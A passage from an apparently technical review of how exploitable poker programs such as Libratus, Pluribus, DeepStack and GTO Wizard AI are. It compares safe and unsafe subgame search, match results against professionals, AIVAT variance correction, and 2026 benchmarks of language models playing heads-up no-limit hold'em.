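$\sigma'$ is the strategy after searching, and $\sigma^*$ is the least exploitable strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the part of the game the search covers. $\Delta$ is the largest error in the estimated value of any opposing hand in any subgame.

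Neither quantity on the right side of the bound is known for Libratus. $\sigma^*$ keeps all the blueprint's mistakes from the first two rounds, and a single badly misjudged hand sets $\Delta$ for the whole game. If one estimate were wrong by one big blind, the bound would allow an extra 2,000 mbb/h. The theorem also does not cover the unsafe search that Libratus uses at the start of the turn.

### Tests of card abstraction in smaller games

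In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving*, Brown and Sandholm tested these methods in games small enough to compute an exact best response. Flop hold'em ends after the betting on the flop, and turn hold'em ends after the betting on the turn. A full strategy takes up 1.1 gigabytes for a small version of flop hold'em, 4 for a large version and 35 for turn hold'em. Players had only two bet sizes.

The blueprint for each game grouped hands together on the last round, and the program then searched that round treating every hand separately. The flop has 1,286,792 distinct combinations of private and public cards, which the blueprint sorted into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups. For turn hold'em, the most detailed blueprint sorted 55 million combinations into 20,000 groups. The table gives the exact exploitability in mbb/h, from the extended version of Brown and Sandholm's paper.

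| Method | Large flop game, 200 groups | Large flop game, 2,000 | Large flop game, 30,000 | Turn game, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe search | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Safe re-solving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Reach with estimates and allowance for error | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

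Ordinary safe re-solving only ensures that no opposing hand does better than it did against the blueprint. Maxmargin also makes the smallest reduction in any opposing hand's expected winnings as large as possible. In the coin game from the section on convergence theorems, it cuts the average loss from the blueprint's $0.50 to $0.375.

Reach methods also account for mistakes the opponent must have made to arrive with a certain hand. For example, players should usually fold a seven and a two of different suits before the flop. If a search makes that hand slightly more valuable on the turn, the opponent still loses by playing it, so the search can concentrate on hands the opponent is more likely to hold. Brown and Sandholm call the loss from the earlier mistake a gift, and they raise the limit on the hand's value by that amount.

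Gifts are a problem when a program searches different parts of the game separately. Suppose that in the coin game, a player who sees heads can sell for $0.50 or play on, and playing on leads at random to one of two identical guessing games. The blueprint guesses heads and tails equally often in both, so it loses $0.25 on average. A player with heads gives up $0.50 by playing on, and this gift lets a search of one guessing game safely guess tails every time there. But if the program does this in both guessing games, a player with heads earns $1 by playing on, and the average loss is $0.25 again. If the search splits the gift between the two, it guesses tails three quarters of the time in each, and the average loss falls to zero.

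There are 1,755 distinct flops, so splitting each gift evenly among them leaves very little for each. Brown and Sandholm tried ignoring the split and multiplying the gifts by 1,755. This lowered exploitability further, to 8.8 mbb/h in the large flop game and 70.7 mbb/h in the turn game, but it weakens the guarantee. In one flop game, multiplying by about 1,000 gave the best result, and multiplying by 100,000 did worse than using no gifts.

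The method in the last row also allows for errors in the estimates. Suppose the search estimates that two opposing hands are worth 1 and 10. One strategy would hold them to 0.99 and 9.99, and another would hold them to 1.01 and 0. A strict method rejects the second strategy because one hand slightly exceeds its limit, although that strategy is much better if the estimates are even a little off. Treating each estimate as the centre of a range of values lets the search choose the second strategy.

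The estimates account for most of the improvement. In the turn game, the best method in the table that kept the strict guarantee had an exploitability of 233.5 mbb/h, compared with 72.6 for the method with estimates. The article on Libratus reports the 72.6 figure as a result of safe subgame solving, although the method with estimates does not guarantee a strategy at least as good as the blueprint.

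Unsafe search did well in most of these tests, but with the finest blueprint for the large flop game it made the program almost ten times as exploitable. Brown and Sandholm cite this as an example of the method's variability and do not identify a cause. Libratus relies on one unsafe search when it reaches the turn. The closest test is the turn game, where the search also began with the turn card. The unsafe result there was only about 7 mbb/h worse than the best safe result in the table, but this was one game with two bet sizes, so it does not rule out a failure like the one in the flop game.

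The conference paper and its extended version give different figures for the small flop game with 30,000 groups. The blueprint's exploitability is 91.28 mbb/h in the conference paper and 9.128 in the extended version, and all the other figures for 30,000 groups differ by the same factor of ten. The lower figures fit the trend better, since the blueprint's exploitability is 88.7 with 200 groups and 37.4 with 2,000. The relative performance of the methods is the same in both sets.

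### Re-solving against an unlisted bet

In the other main experiment, Brown and Sandholm used a version of flop hold'em with bets of half, three quarters and the whole pot. They allowed one bet before the flop and three on the flop, and did not group any cards. The blueprint for one player lacked the three-quarter bet. When the opponent made that bet, the program either translated it to a neighbouring size chosen at random or re-solved the rest of the hand. It re-solved again if the opponent repeated the bet later.

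| Reply to the unlisted bet | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
| Translation | 1,465 |
| Safe re-solving from after the bet | 150.2 |
| Reach-Maxmargin from before the bet | 149.2 |
| Unsafe search from before the bet | 148.3 |
| Maxmargin from after the bet | 122.0 |
| Reach-Maxmargin from after the bet | 119.1 |

When an opponent makes a bet that is not in the blueprint, unsafe search has to start at the decision where the opponent made it, because the blueprint does not give the probability that each hand would make that bet. The search adds the bet to the opponent's options and recomputes the replies to all of them. If the bet is the first action of the game, the program has to solve the whole game again.

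All the re-solving methods reduced exploitability by a factor of about ten or more. With translation, the program could lose more than it would by folding every hand, even though it lacked only one bet size and knew a size on either side of it. This agrees with LBR's results against Full Cards, though 1,465 is the exact worst-case loss in the small game tested.

### What carries over to the full game

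The experiments are good evidence that re-solving is much less exploitable than translation, and that treating each hand separately during search undoes much of the harm from grouping hands. It is harder to infer how large these gains are for Libratus. In the re-solving experiment the blueprint distinguished every hand, and Brown and Sandholm thought its value estimates were probably quite accurate. Libratus takes its estimates from a blueprint that groups hands, with about 22 combinations per group on the turn and 1,900 on the river. Its opponents can also choose from thousands of bet sizes, while the best responder in the test had one bet size that the program lacked.

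Libratus does not re-solve on the first two rounds. It handles unlisted bets there with translation, the method that lost 1,465 mbb/h in the experiment. Its list of early bets is dense, so the gaps between them are probably much smaller than the one between half the pot and the whole pot. Brown and Sandholm judge the error to be small, but they report no measurement of it in the full game. An opponent trying to exploit Libratus would probably start with unlisted bets on these rounds.

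The turn game gives a rough indication of how much exploitability can remain after a search. Even with no grouping before the turn and only two bet sizes, the best method left the program exploitable for about 71 mbb/h. Libratus has a much finer blueprint on the turn but must handle another round of cards and many more bets, and there is no reliable way to tell which effect is larger.

### What an exploiter test of Libratus would need

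It is unclear whether anyone has run LBR or another exploiter against Libratus. As with DeepStack, such a test would need the program's strategy for every possible private hand at each decision point reached. On the turn and river, a single search would provide that strategy.

Each bet the exploiter considers on those rounds would again require its own search. Libratus used 100 processors during its match, according to Brown and Sandholm's 2019 paper on Pluribus, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*.

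Testing the flop bets would take much less computation. Libratus's replies to them are already in the blueprint, and an exploiter that only checks, calls or folds afterwards triggers just one search, at the start of the turn. This setup matches the flop-only test of DeepStack and would directly target Libratus's rounding.

The tester must hide some random choices from the exploiter, including the percentage by which Libratus has changed its bet sizes, until the bets reveal it. The tester would also have to specify which night's version of the blueprint was in use, since Libratus changed during the match.

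Access is the remaining obstacle. Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode for the main components but withheld the code because people play the game for money. They also licensed the technology exclusively to Strategic Machine, a company they have a stake in. Someone could build an imitation from the pseudocode, as Zarick and colleagues did with DeepStack, but the imitation's exploitability would not be a bound on that of Libratus.

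### Exploitability with more than two players

The guarantee that an equilibrium strategy gives in a two-player zero-sum game fails with three players. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails at the same time. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise, the odd one out pays one chip to each of the others. "Everyone plays heads" is an equilibrium because a player who switched alone would lose two chips, and "everyone plays tails" is an equilibrium for the same reason. But if one player follows the heads equilibrium while the other two follow the tails equilibrium, that player loses two chips every round, although all three have chosen an equilibrium strategy.

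Brown and Sandholm make the same point with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a place on a ring and wants to be far from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many of them, so players who each pick one independently are unlikely to end up evenly spaced.

When one opponent changes strategy, money can also move between the other players. With three players, a mistake that costs one opponent one chip could give another player three chips and cost the third player two. An equilibrium ensures only that the player who changes strategy does not gain.

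### One deviating player, or several

Researchers can still measure how much a single player would gain by deviating. For a table of six strategies $\sigma$, the average gain is

$$\delta(\sigma) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\left[\max_{\sigma_i'} u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)\right]$$

which is NashConv divided by the number of players. If all six players are copies of Pluribus, their winnings add up to zero. The formula then gives the average winnings of a best responder who plays in each seat in turn against five copies. A result of 300 mbb/h would mean that each copy loses 60 on average.

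This test would measure how close six copies of the program are to an equilibrium with one another, but it would not put an upper bound on what one copy could lose to five other players. Dewey and colleagues did a version of this test in three-player Liar's Poker by training exploiters against Solly. One of the Pluribus match formats was also similar to this test, with a professional instead of a best responder playing against five copies.

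In the three-player coin game, two colluding opponents can beat a strategy that neither can beat alone. Tossing a fair coin is a third equilibrium. If one opponent always plays heads instead, all three players still average zero, so a single deviation gains nothing and a one-player test would rate the strategy as perfect. If both opponents always play heads, the player who tosses the coin is the odd one out half the time and loses one chip per round on average.

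Colluders at a poker table can also share their cards. Before the flop, a player who knows only their own hand faces 1,225 possible hands for any one opponent. Five colluders who pool their hands can see ten cards, which leaves 861 possible hands for the sixth player. They can then raise in turn to drive that player out of pots.

The worst case against five colluders is still well defined, because the colluders act as a single opponent in a two-player zero-sum game. But the best possible strategy for the sixth player may lose money in it. Folding every hand costs the blinds, an average of

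$$\frac{500 + 1{,}000}{6} = 250 \text{ mbb/h}$$

so the best guarantee, averaged over the seats, lies somewhere between a loss of 250 mbb/h and breaking even. To judge a program by its loss to colluders, a researcher would need to know that figure, and the cancellation that makes the value drop out in the heads-up game does not help here.

### How Pluribus departs from the safe methods

Brown and Sandholm's stated goal was to build a program that consistently beats people, including elite professionals. They did not set out to compute an equilibrium, pointing out that no efficient algorithm is known for finding one in games with three or more players, and that playing one might not be wise anyway.

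Pluribus computes its blueprint with a form of CFR, which is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with six players. CFR still guarantees that regret per pass shrinks towards zero, and that the strategy eventually stops using any action that is always worse than another. These properties are much weaker than low exploitability. In the coin game, for example, "everyone plays heads" has both properties, but a player who plays heads loses two chips a round if both opponents play tails.

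During play, Pluribus uses its blueprint before the flop and searches from the flop onwards. It also searches before the flop if an opponent's bet is far from every size in the blueprint, and otherwise rounds the bet to a nearby size. The search considers between 1 and 14 bet sizes at each decision. It keeps every hand separate on the current betting round but groups hands on later rounds, so its estimates of later play still rely on some card abstraction.

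Each search starts with hands drawn from the ranges implied by the blueprint or the previous search. Unlike safe re-solving, the method does not let opponents take a stored value, so it puts no limit on the extra loss if their real ranges differ from the assumed ones.

Libratus always searched to the end of the hand, but with six players this takes too much computation. Pluribus stops earlier and lets every player still in the hand choose among four strategies for the rest of it: the blueprint and versions of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. This extends Modicum's method to several players and has the same weakness against continuations that the options leave out. The four options give 16 combinations of continuations with two players left and 4,096 with six.

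### What nobody has published about Pluribus

The Pluribus article gives no figure for how much the program could lose in the worst case, either to one deviating player or to colluders. Its evidence about weaknesses comes from the match, and Brown and Sandholm take the program's steady results there as a sign that the professionals could not find any to exploit.

Brown and Sandholm also caution that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 beat top players at first, but people learned to beat them with more experience. They suggest this may be because the programs' training methods do not necessarily converge to an equilibrium. Pluribus's training in the six-player game does not necessarily converge to one either, and each of its opponents had at most 10,000 hands in which to learn.

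In principle, an exploiter could be tested against Pluribus. Five fixed copies of Pluribus are as predictable to an exploiter as one fixed heads-up opponent, and the program runs on two processors. But each search takes 1 to 33 seconds, so checking 56 bets for one decision could take half an hour. Five opponents can also hold about 1.2 × 10^15 combinations of hands before the flop, compared with 1,225 for one heads-up opponent. An exploiter would have to sample these combinations or treat the five ranges as nearly independent. As with Libratus, Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode but not the code.

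Records of the match hands are a poor substitute for access to the program. In 10,000 hands, Pluribus would be dealt a pair of aces about 45 times on average, or seven or eight times in each seat. An analyst could compare its opening bets with those of professionals, but would have at most a few examples of how it plays a given hand after a particular series of bets.

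## What matches against people and other programs reveal about exploitability

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks rock ties on average with an equilibrium player, even though the first has the highest possible exploitability and the second has the lowest.

The same thing happens in poker. In the simplified river hand from the section on exact calculations, the bettor holds an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless one otherwise, and the only bet is the size of the pot. An equilibrium bettor always bets the unbeatable hand and bluffs with half of the worthless ones. Against a caller who always folds, and against one who always calls, this bettor's average winnings as a fraction of the pot are

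$$\text{always fold: } \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac34 \qquad\qquad \text{always call: } \tfrac12 \times 2 - \tfrac14 \times 1 = \tfrac34$$

The equilibrium caller, who calls half the time, also gives up three quarters of the pot on average, so this bettor's results don't distinguish the three callers. A bettor who knows the habits of the other two wins the whole pot on average, by betting every hand against the one who always folds and only the unbeatable hands against the one who always calls.

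*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. An expected-value mistake is an action that equilibrium play never uses and that loses money to a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is an action that equilibrium play does use, but in the wrong proportion. A fixed equilibrium opponent wins money from expected-value mistakes but not from frequency mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, where every mistake is a frequency mistake, a match against an equilibrium player therefore measures none of a player's weakness, while in poker it measures part of it.

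By the inequality in the first section, the average margin in a two-player match is a lower bound on the loser's exploitability, but it gives no upper bound on the winner's.

### How far apart the two measures can be

Slumbot and Act1 finished within 20 mbb/h of each other in the 2016 competition, but their LBR results differed by about 1,300 mbb/h. Small games allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can compute exploitability exactly.

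In the 2020 version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues trained a program with advantage actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method, for 100,000 hands of Leduc hold'em and 100,000 games of Liar's Dice. They then played it for 1,024 games per pairing against a near-equilibrium strategy computed with 1,000 iterations of CFR+. The exploitabilities below are half the paper's NashConv values, in each game's own units.

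| | Leduc hold'em | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Trained program's loss to CFR+ per game | 0.72 | 0.655 |
| Trained program's exploitability | 2.39 | 0.79 |
| Exploitability of a player who acts at random | 2.37 | 0.78 |

The trained program was slightly more exploitable than random play in both games. The match revealed about 30 per cent of the program's exploitability in Leduc and 83 per cent in Liar's Dice. A match result therefore can't be converted into exploitability at a fixed rate, even when the opponent is nearly perfect.

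### Claudico, 2015

The first match between a program and professionals at no-limit hold'em took place at a Pittsburgh casino from 24 April to 8 May 2015. Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 20,000 hands against each of four heads-up specialists (Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk). *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes the match; Ganzfried had built Claudico with Brown and Sandholm. The specialists played in pairs, with partners in separate rooms, and each received the cards that Claudico held against their partner.

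The specialists finished 732,713 chips ahead, or 92 mbb/h. Ganzfried calls this a relatively decisive win, significant at the 90 per cent level but not at 95. Three of the four specialists beat the program, but Spice and Watts (2015) call the result a statistical tie in the university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*. If the test was two-sided, the standard error was between about 47 and 56 mbb/h, and the 95 per cent interval for the specialists' edge runs from just below zero to about 200 mbb/h.

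As a lower bound on Claudico's exploitability, 92 mbb/h is small beside the thousands that LBR won a year later from programs of broadly similar design. But some of the hands did expose the error that LBR found in Full Cards. Claudico translated each unfamiliar bet at random to one of the two nearest sizes in its abstraction. If those sizes are $A$ and $B$ and the real bet is $x$, all as fractions of the pot, the probability of choosing the smaller size $A$ is

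$$f(x) = \frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

Suppose an opponent bets 100 chips into a pot of 500, and the nearest listed options are a check and a bet of a quarter of the pot. Then $x = 0.2$, $A = 0$ and $B = 0.25$, and Claudico treats the bet as a check one time in six.

Ganzfried reports a hand in which Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit and folded before the flop with about half its stack in the pot. Translation had treated the opponent's raise as a smaller one, so the program played as if it had put in about 7,000 chips when it had put in nearly 10,000. Calling for the remaining 10,000 required a 25 per cent chance of winning to break even. Claudico had about 33 per cent against the opponent's pair of nines, so the fold cost it roughly 30 big blinds on average.

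In another hand, Claudico treated a small raise on the flop as a call, which its formula did with a probability of about 3 per cent. It later folded a strong hand after putting in three quarters of its stack. Poker players analysed these hands in a public forum thread that had 1,609 posts by September 2015. After the match, Polk told Ganzfried that he thought the river was the strongest part of Claudico's game. On the river, Claudico solved the rest of the hand during play instead of looking up its strategy.

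### DeepStack and Libratus

DeepStack's designers recruited professionals through the International Federation of Poker and asked each to play 3,000 hands online within four weeks in November and December 2016. The three best scorers won 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack* lists 33 players from 17 countries and 44,852 hands in all. Only 11 players completed their 3,000 hands, one of them late.

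DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/h in chips and 486 ± 40 after a correction for luck. The table shows its win rates, with 95 per cent intervals, against four of the players who finished.

| Player | After correction for luck (mbb/h) | In chips (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | 70 ± 119 | −515 ± 575 |
| Phil Laak | 212 ± 143 | 774 ± 677 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | 411 ± 138 | −87 ± 753 |
| Muskan Sethi | 1,009 ± 184 | 2,144 ± 1,019 |

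Sturc won chips from DeepStack at ten times the rate a professional hopes for, but after the correction for luck he was slightly behind. With that correction, DeepStack was ahead of all 11 players who finished, and its lead was statistically significant against everyone except Sturc.

DeepStack's average win of 486 mbb/h is a lower bound on how exploitable its professional opponents were, and it depends heavily on who they were. Two of the players who finished their matches lost about 1,000 mbb/h, more than they would have lost by folding every hand. Brown and Sandholm note that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in heads-up play.

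In January 2017 Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days. Les and Kim had previously played Claudico. Each player received $20,000, and the four divided another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the lowest scorer. Libratus won by 147 mbb/h and beat all four individually. The published p-value of 0.0002, which assumes that the hands were independent, implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/h.

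Libratus also beat Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 competition's bankroll ranking, by 63 ± 28 mbb/h. The specialists lost more than twice as much to Libratus as Baby Tartanian8 did. This does not make them more exploitable than Baby Tartanian8, which Lisý and Bowling expected to be highly exploitable. Libratus mostly did not adapt to its opponents, so it probably did not target Baby Tartanian8's main weaknesses.

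### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus at six-player tables in two formats. In the first, five professionals at a time played against one copy of the program, for a total of 10,000 hands over 12 days. They came from a pool of 13, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. Every player kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could track each opponent's habits. They shared $50,000, earning between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand depending on their results. In the second format, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus.

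| Match | Hands | Pluribus's result (mbb/h) | Standard error | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Five copies, one professional | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |
| of which against Elias | 5,000 | 40 | 22 | 0.033 |
| of which against Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 | 20 | 0.107 |

These results include a correction for luck. Brown and Sandholm used one-sided tests, but a two-sided 95 per cent interval for the first format runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/h, so the evidence that Pluribus was ahead is good but not overwhelming.

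The steady results over the 12 days are weak evidence that the professionals found nothing to exploit, because the match could not have shown gradual learning. The win rate over each half of 5,000 hands has a standard error of about 35 mbb/h, so the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 50 mbb/h. The professionals would have had to improve by nearly 100 mbb/h between halves for the change to be distinguishable from chance. Libratus's 120,000 hands are better evidence, since its opponents had much longer to learn. But Libratus was also adding to its strategy each night, so its weaknesses were changing while they studied them.

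### How many hands a small edge takes

The chip results of the DeepStack match show how noisy no-limit hold'em is. A 95 per cent interval of ± 220 mbb/h is a standard error of about 112, so the standard deviation of a single hand was

$$\frac{220}{1.96} \times \sqrt{44{,}852} \approx 23{,}800 \text{ mbb}$$

or about 24 big blinds. To detect an average edge of $\delta$ from raw results, the interval must be no wider than the edge itself, which takes

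$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 23{,}800}{\delta}\right)^2$$

hands. For the 50 mbb/h that a professional hopes to win, $n$ is about 870,000. At 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, one person would need a year. Even then, a player whose true edge is 50 would reach statistical significance only about half the time, because luck would put half of all such matches below the threshold. Raising the chance to 80 per cent takes about 1.8 million hands.

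*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a doctoral thesis, makes the same point with Claudico's match, in which a loss of more than 90 mbb/h over 80,000 hands was only borderline statistically significant. Duplicate deals help, as the Claudico organisers knew, but they cancel only the luck of the cards, not the luck that comes from two players playing the same hands differently.

The correction for the DeepStack and Pluribus matches was AIVAT, which Neil Burch and three colleagues introduced in 2016. It uses the program's known strategy in two ways. It replaces the program's actual hand with its whole range, averaging the result over every hand it could have held on that line of play. It also estimates the value of the position before and after each random event, and subtracts the difference:

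$$\text{adjusted result} = \text{result over the range} - \sum_k \left(V_k - \mathbb{E}[V_k]\right)$$

The events $k$ are the cards and the program's own random choices, $V_k$ is the estimated value after the event, and $\mathbb{E}[V_k]$ is the average over everything that could have happened. If the turn card raises the program's estimated value from 5 big blinds to 15, AIVAT subtracts 10 big blinds from the program's result. The bracketed terms average zero even when the estimates are poor, so the adjusted result is unbiased. Better estimates remove more of the noise.

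In the DeepStack match, AIVAT narrowed the interval from ± 220 to ± 40. Without it, the same narrowing would take about thirty times as many hands, so AIVAT reduces the 870,000 hands to roughly 29,000. It cannot correct for the luck in a person's own random choices, because nobody knows that person's strategy. For the same reason, Brown and Sandholm could not determine how well each of the 13 professionals had played at their shared table.

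### What a professional sees and what LBR sees

LBR has access to the program's probabilities for each response to a bet, for every private hand the program could hold. A professional who makes the same bet sees one action, which the program draws at random from the probabilities for its actual hand. The professional sees that hand only if play reaches a showdown.

Suppose the program bets the pot on the river, and 40 per cent of the hands it bets are bluffs. The right share is one third, at which a caller breaks even. At 40 per cent, calling every time earns

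$$0.4 \times 2 - 0.6 \times 1 = 0.2$$

of the pot. LBR can work out the 40 per cent before it calls for the first time. A professional who calls and counts the bluffs needs about 200 such showdowns to distinguish 40 per cent from a third with 95 per cent confidence. If the situation comes up once in 1,000 hands, that takes 200,000 hands, more than the whole Libratus match.

The professionals who played Libratus had more information than a normal opponent gets. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes an interview in which Noam Brown recalls that they received a log of every hand Libratus had held. He says a player normally sees perhaps a third of hands reach showdown, and that the poker community was surprised the professionals lost even with the log to study.

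The log of Libratus's 120,000 hands was most useful for studying the start of a hand. Libratus would have held any given pair as dealer about 270 times, enough to estimate how often it raised with that pair to within about six percentage points. Each of the 1,755 distinct flops came up fewer than 70 times on average, and those hands were divided among many betting sequences and more than a thousand private hands, so the log would contain no earlier example of most river decisions.

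People don't need to learn each situation separately, though. A professional who suspects that a program folds too often to large bets can pool evidence from every board and round. If the tendency shows up in one hand out of 20, then 200 observations take only 4,000 hands. Matches with professionals are therefore a fair test for broad, frequent errors, such as Claudico's handling of unusual bet sizes, but a poor test for errors in narrow situations, which a best responder can steer the game towards.

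### The case against exploitability as the main measure

Professionals with money at stake look for weaknesses, and they are the kind of opponent a poker program meets in practice. A program may never face a true best responder. LBR and the later exploiters came closer to being one only because the programs' designers gave them access to the strategies.

Exploitability can also rate a strong program as badly as a hopeless one, as in the chess example from the first section. A poker program could play a perfect equilibrium strategy except that it folds whenever an opponent raises to exactly 1,337 chips. A best responder would make that raise before the flop in every hand, winning the big blind when the program posts it and whatever the program has put in when it sits in the other seat. The program's exploitability would therefore be above the 750 mbb/h of a player who folds every hand. Yet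 an opponent who doesn't know the number would probably play thousands of hands without finding it and would lose on average, so matches against real opponents would quickly distinguish the program from the player who always folds.

The argument for measuring exploitability is that opponents may eventually find a flaw that past matches didn't reveal, and that a win rate depends on who happened to play. DeepStack's result would have been quite different against the four specialists who played Libratus. Which measure is more useful depends on the purpose. A researcher needs the worst case to judge whether an algorithm approaches equilibrium, or whether a strategy is safe once others can study it. To estimate what a program would earn at a table next month, someone needs its win rates against the people at that table.

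Low exploitability does not maximise earnings either. *AlphaExploitem* compares two programs in Leduc hold'em against weak, hand-coded opponents. The program that studied each opponent's previous hands won about 1.0 big blind per hand, while a version trained only on self-play in the style of AlphaHoldem won about 0.5.

### Slumbot and GTO Wizard as yardsticks

The annual competition ended in 2018, with Slumbot as its last champion. In 2021 Eric Jackson opened a public interface for playing against Slumbot, and it became the usual opponent for new programs. A win rate against Slumbot is a lower bound on Slumbot's exploitability. Its strategy is fixed and comes from an abstraction, so a new program can also beat it by having a style that happens to exploit its particular weaknesses.

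GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training tools, has since offered its own program as an opponent. GTO Wizard AI computes its strategy during play, using neural networks trained by self-play. Provost and colleagues, who work for the company, report that it beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/h over 150,000 hands in 2022. They describe its strategy as having close to zero exploitability, but their evidence for its strength is the match with Slumbot, which cannot establish how exploitable the program is.

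Provost and colleagues also ran four simple players against GTO Wizard AI for 5,000 hands each. A best responder's winnings against three of them are known or easy to estimate, so the comparison shows how much of a player's weakness this benchmark detects.

| Player | Loss to GTO Wizard AI (mbb/h) | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Always fold (checks when it can) | 646 | 750 |
| Always call | 2,411 | about 50,000 |
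| Always all-in | 3,806 | roughly 15,000 |

The estimate for the all-in player is rough. A best responder calls with the better half of starting hands, which win about 57 or 58 per cent of the time against random cards. Each call earns about 30 big blinds on average, so the average over all hands, including folds, is about 15.

GTO Wizard AI won less than 5 per cent of what a best responder would win from the player who always calls. The all-in player loses more to it than the always-call player does but is about a third as exploitable, so its winnings do not rank the two correctly by exploitability. The program plays almost the same way against everybody, so it keeps bluffing an opponent who never folds. Provost and colleagues acknowledge that, because GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents, the benchmark measures only expected-value mistakes. They name opponent modelling as future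 work that would let the benchmark measure exploitability.

### Language models at the table in 2026

Provost and colleagues gave general-purpose language models a text description of each hand and asked for an action. The models had no calculators or other tools. GPT-4 lost 1,362 mbb/h to GTO Wizard AI. GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting lost 160 ± 30 mbb/h, the best result in their March 2026 table. The loss shrank by almost 90 per cent between models released less than three years apart.

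Chip totals alone would have been misleading. GPT-5.4 finished its 5,000 hands 291 mbb/h ahead of GTO Wizard AI, but AIVAT adjusted that to a loss of 178 mbb/h. Averaging over the program's whole range reduced the lead to 55, correcting for lucky cards took off 96, and correcting for the program's own random choices took off another 138. Claude Opus 4.6 also won chips but lost after the correction.

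Some published results lack this protection. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) reports 100-hand matches between Slumbot and each of nine language models. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, won by 2.8 big blinds per hand, about 14 times GTO Wizard AI's margin over the same program. With a standard deviation of 24 big blinds per hand, the 95 per cent interval after 100 hands is about ± 4.7 big blinds per hand. All nine results, from −1.8 to +2.8, are within that range of zero, so the matches are too short to distinguish any of the models from Slumbot or from each other.

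*SpinGPT* (2025) reports a 30,000-hand match between Slumbot and a language model trained to play three-player tournaments. The model won by 134 ± 129 mbb/h, after a patch replaced its all-in bets with smaller ones because Slumbot plays with deeper stacks. The interval runs from 5 to 263 mbb/h, so the model may be far better than Slumbot or barely ahead.

In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) use rules written by experienced players to guide a language model. An ordinary program labels each situation by the cards, the betting so far and the strength of the hand. It then picks the matching advice from the rules and narrows the legal actions to a few reasonable ones. The language model makes the final choice. The table gives losses to GTO Wizard AI with one standard error.

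| Player | Without the rules (mbb/h) | With the rules (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 132 ± 25 | 57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 ± 44 | 80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 ± 28 | 87 ± 64 |
| Rules alone, no language model | – | 132 ± 19 |
| Slumbot | 194 ± 41 | – |

Li and colleagues conclude that their players outperform Slumbot, but note that the comparison is indirect. It shows that the players make fewer or smaller expected-value mistakes than Slumbot, but not that they would beat it, and they could be more exploitable.

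The rules-only player is the clearest warning against judging exploitability by match results. It always takes the first action on its list, so it never mixes its play after the flop, yet it loses less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot does. An opponent who read the published code could infer much of its hand from each bet. GTO Wizard AI doesn't do this, so a player loses nothing to it by always making the same one of several equally good choices.

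Provost and colleagues think current language models are probably highly exploitable too, because they choose an action for the hand they hold without considering which other hands they could have. GPT-5.3, for example, re-raised before the flop only with its very best hands, so an opponent could safely fold most hands to the re-raise. It also misread the suits of its cards in about 2 per cent of hands. Nobody has yet estimated how much an opponent could win from these flaws.

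Cost is one reason. Li and colleagues paid about $0.30 per hand for GPT-5.5, or $0.10 per decision if a hand contains three. To evaluate a single bet in a single position, LBR would need the model's reply with each of the roughly 1,225 hands it could hold. Sampling each reply 20 times would give only rough probabilities, yet it would take 24,500 queries and cost about $2,450. The rules-only player would be far cheaper to test, since it needs no language model and anyone can download it.
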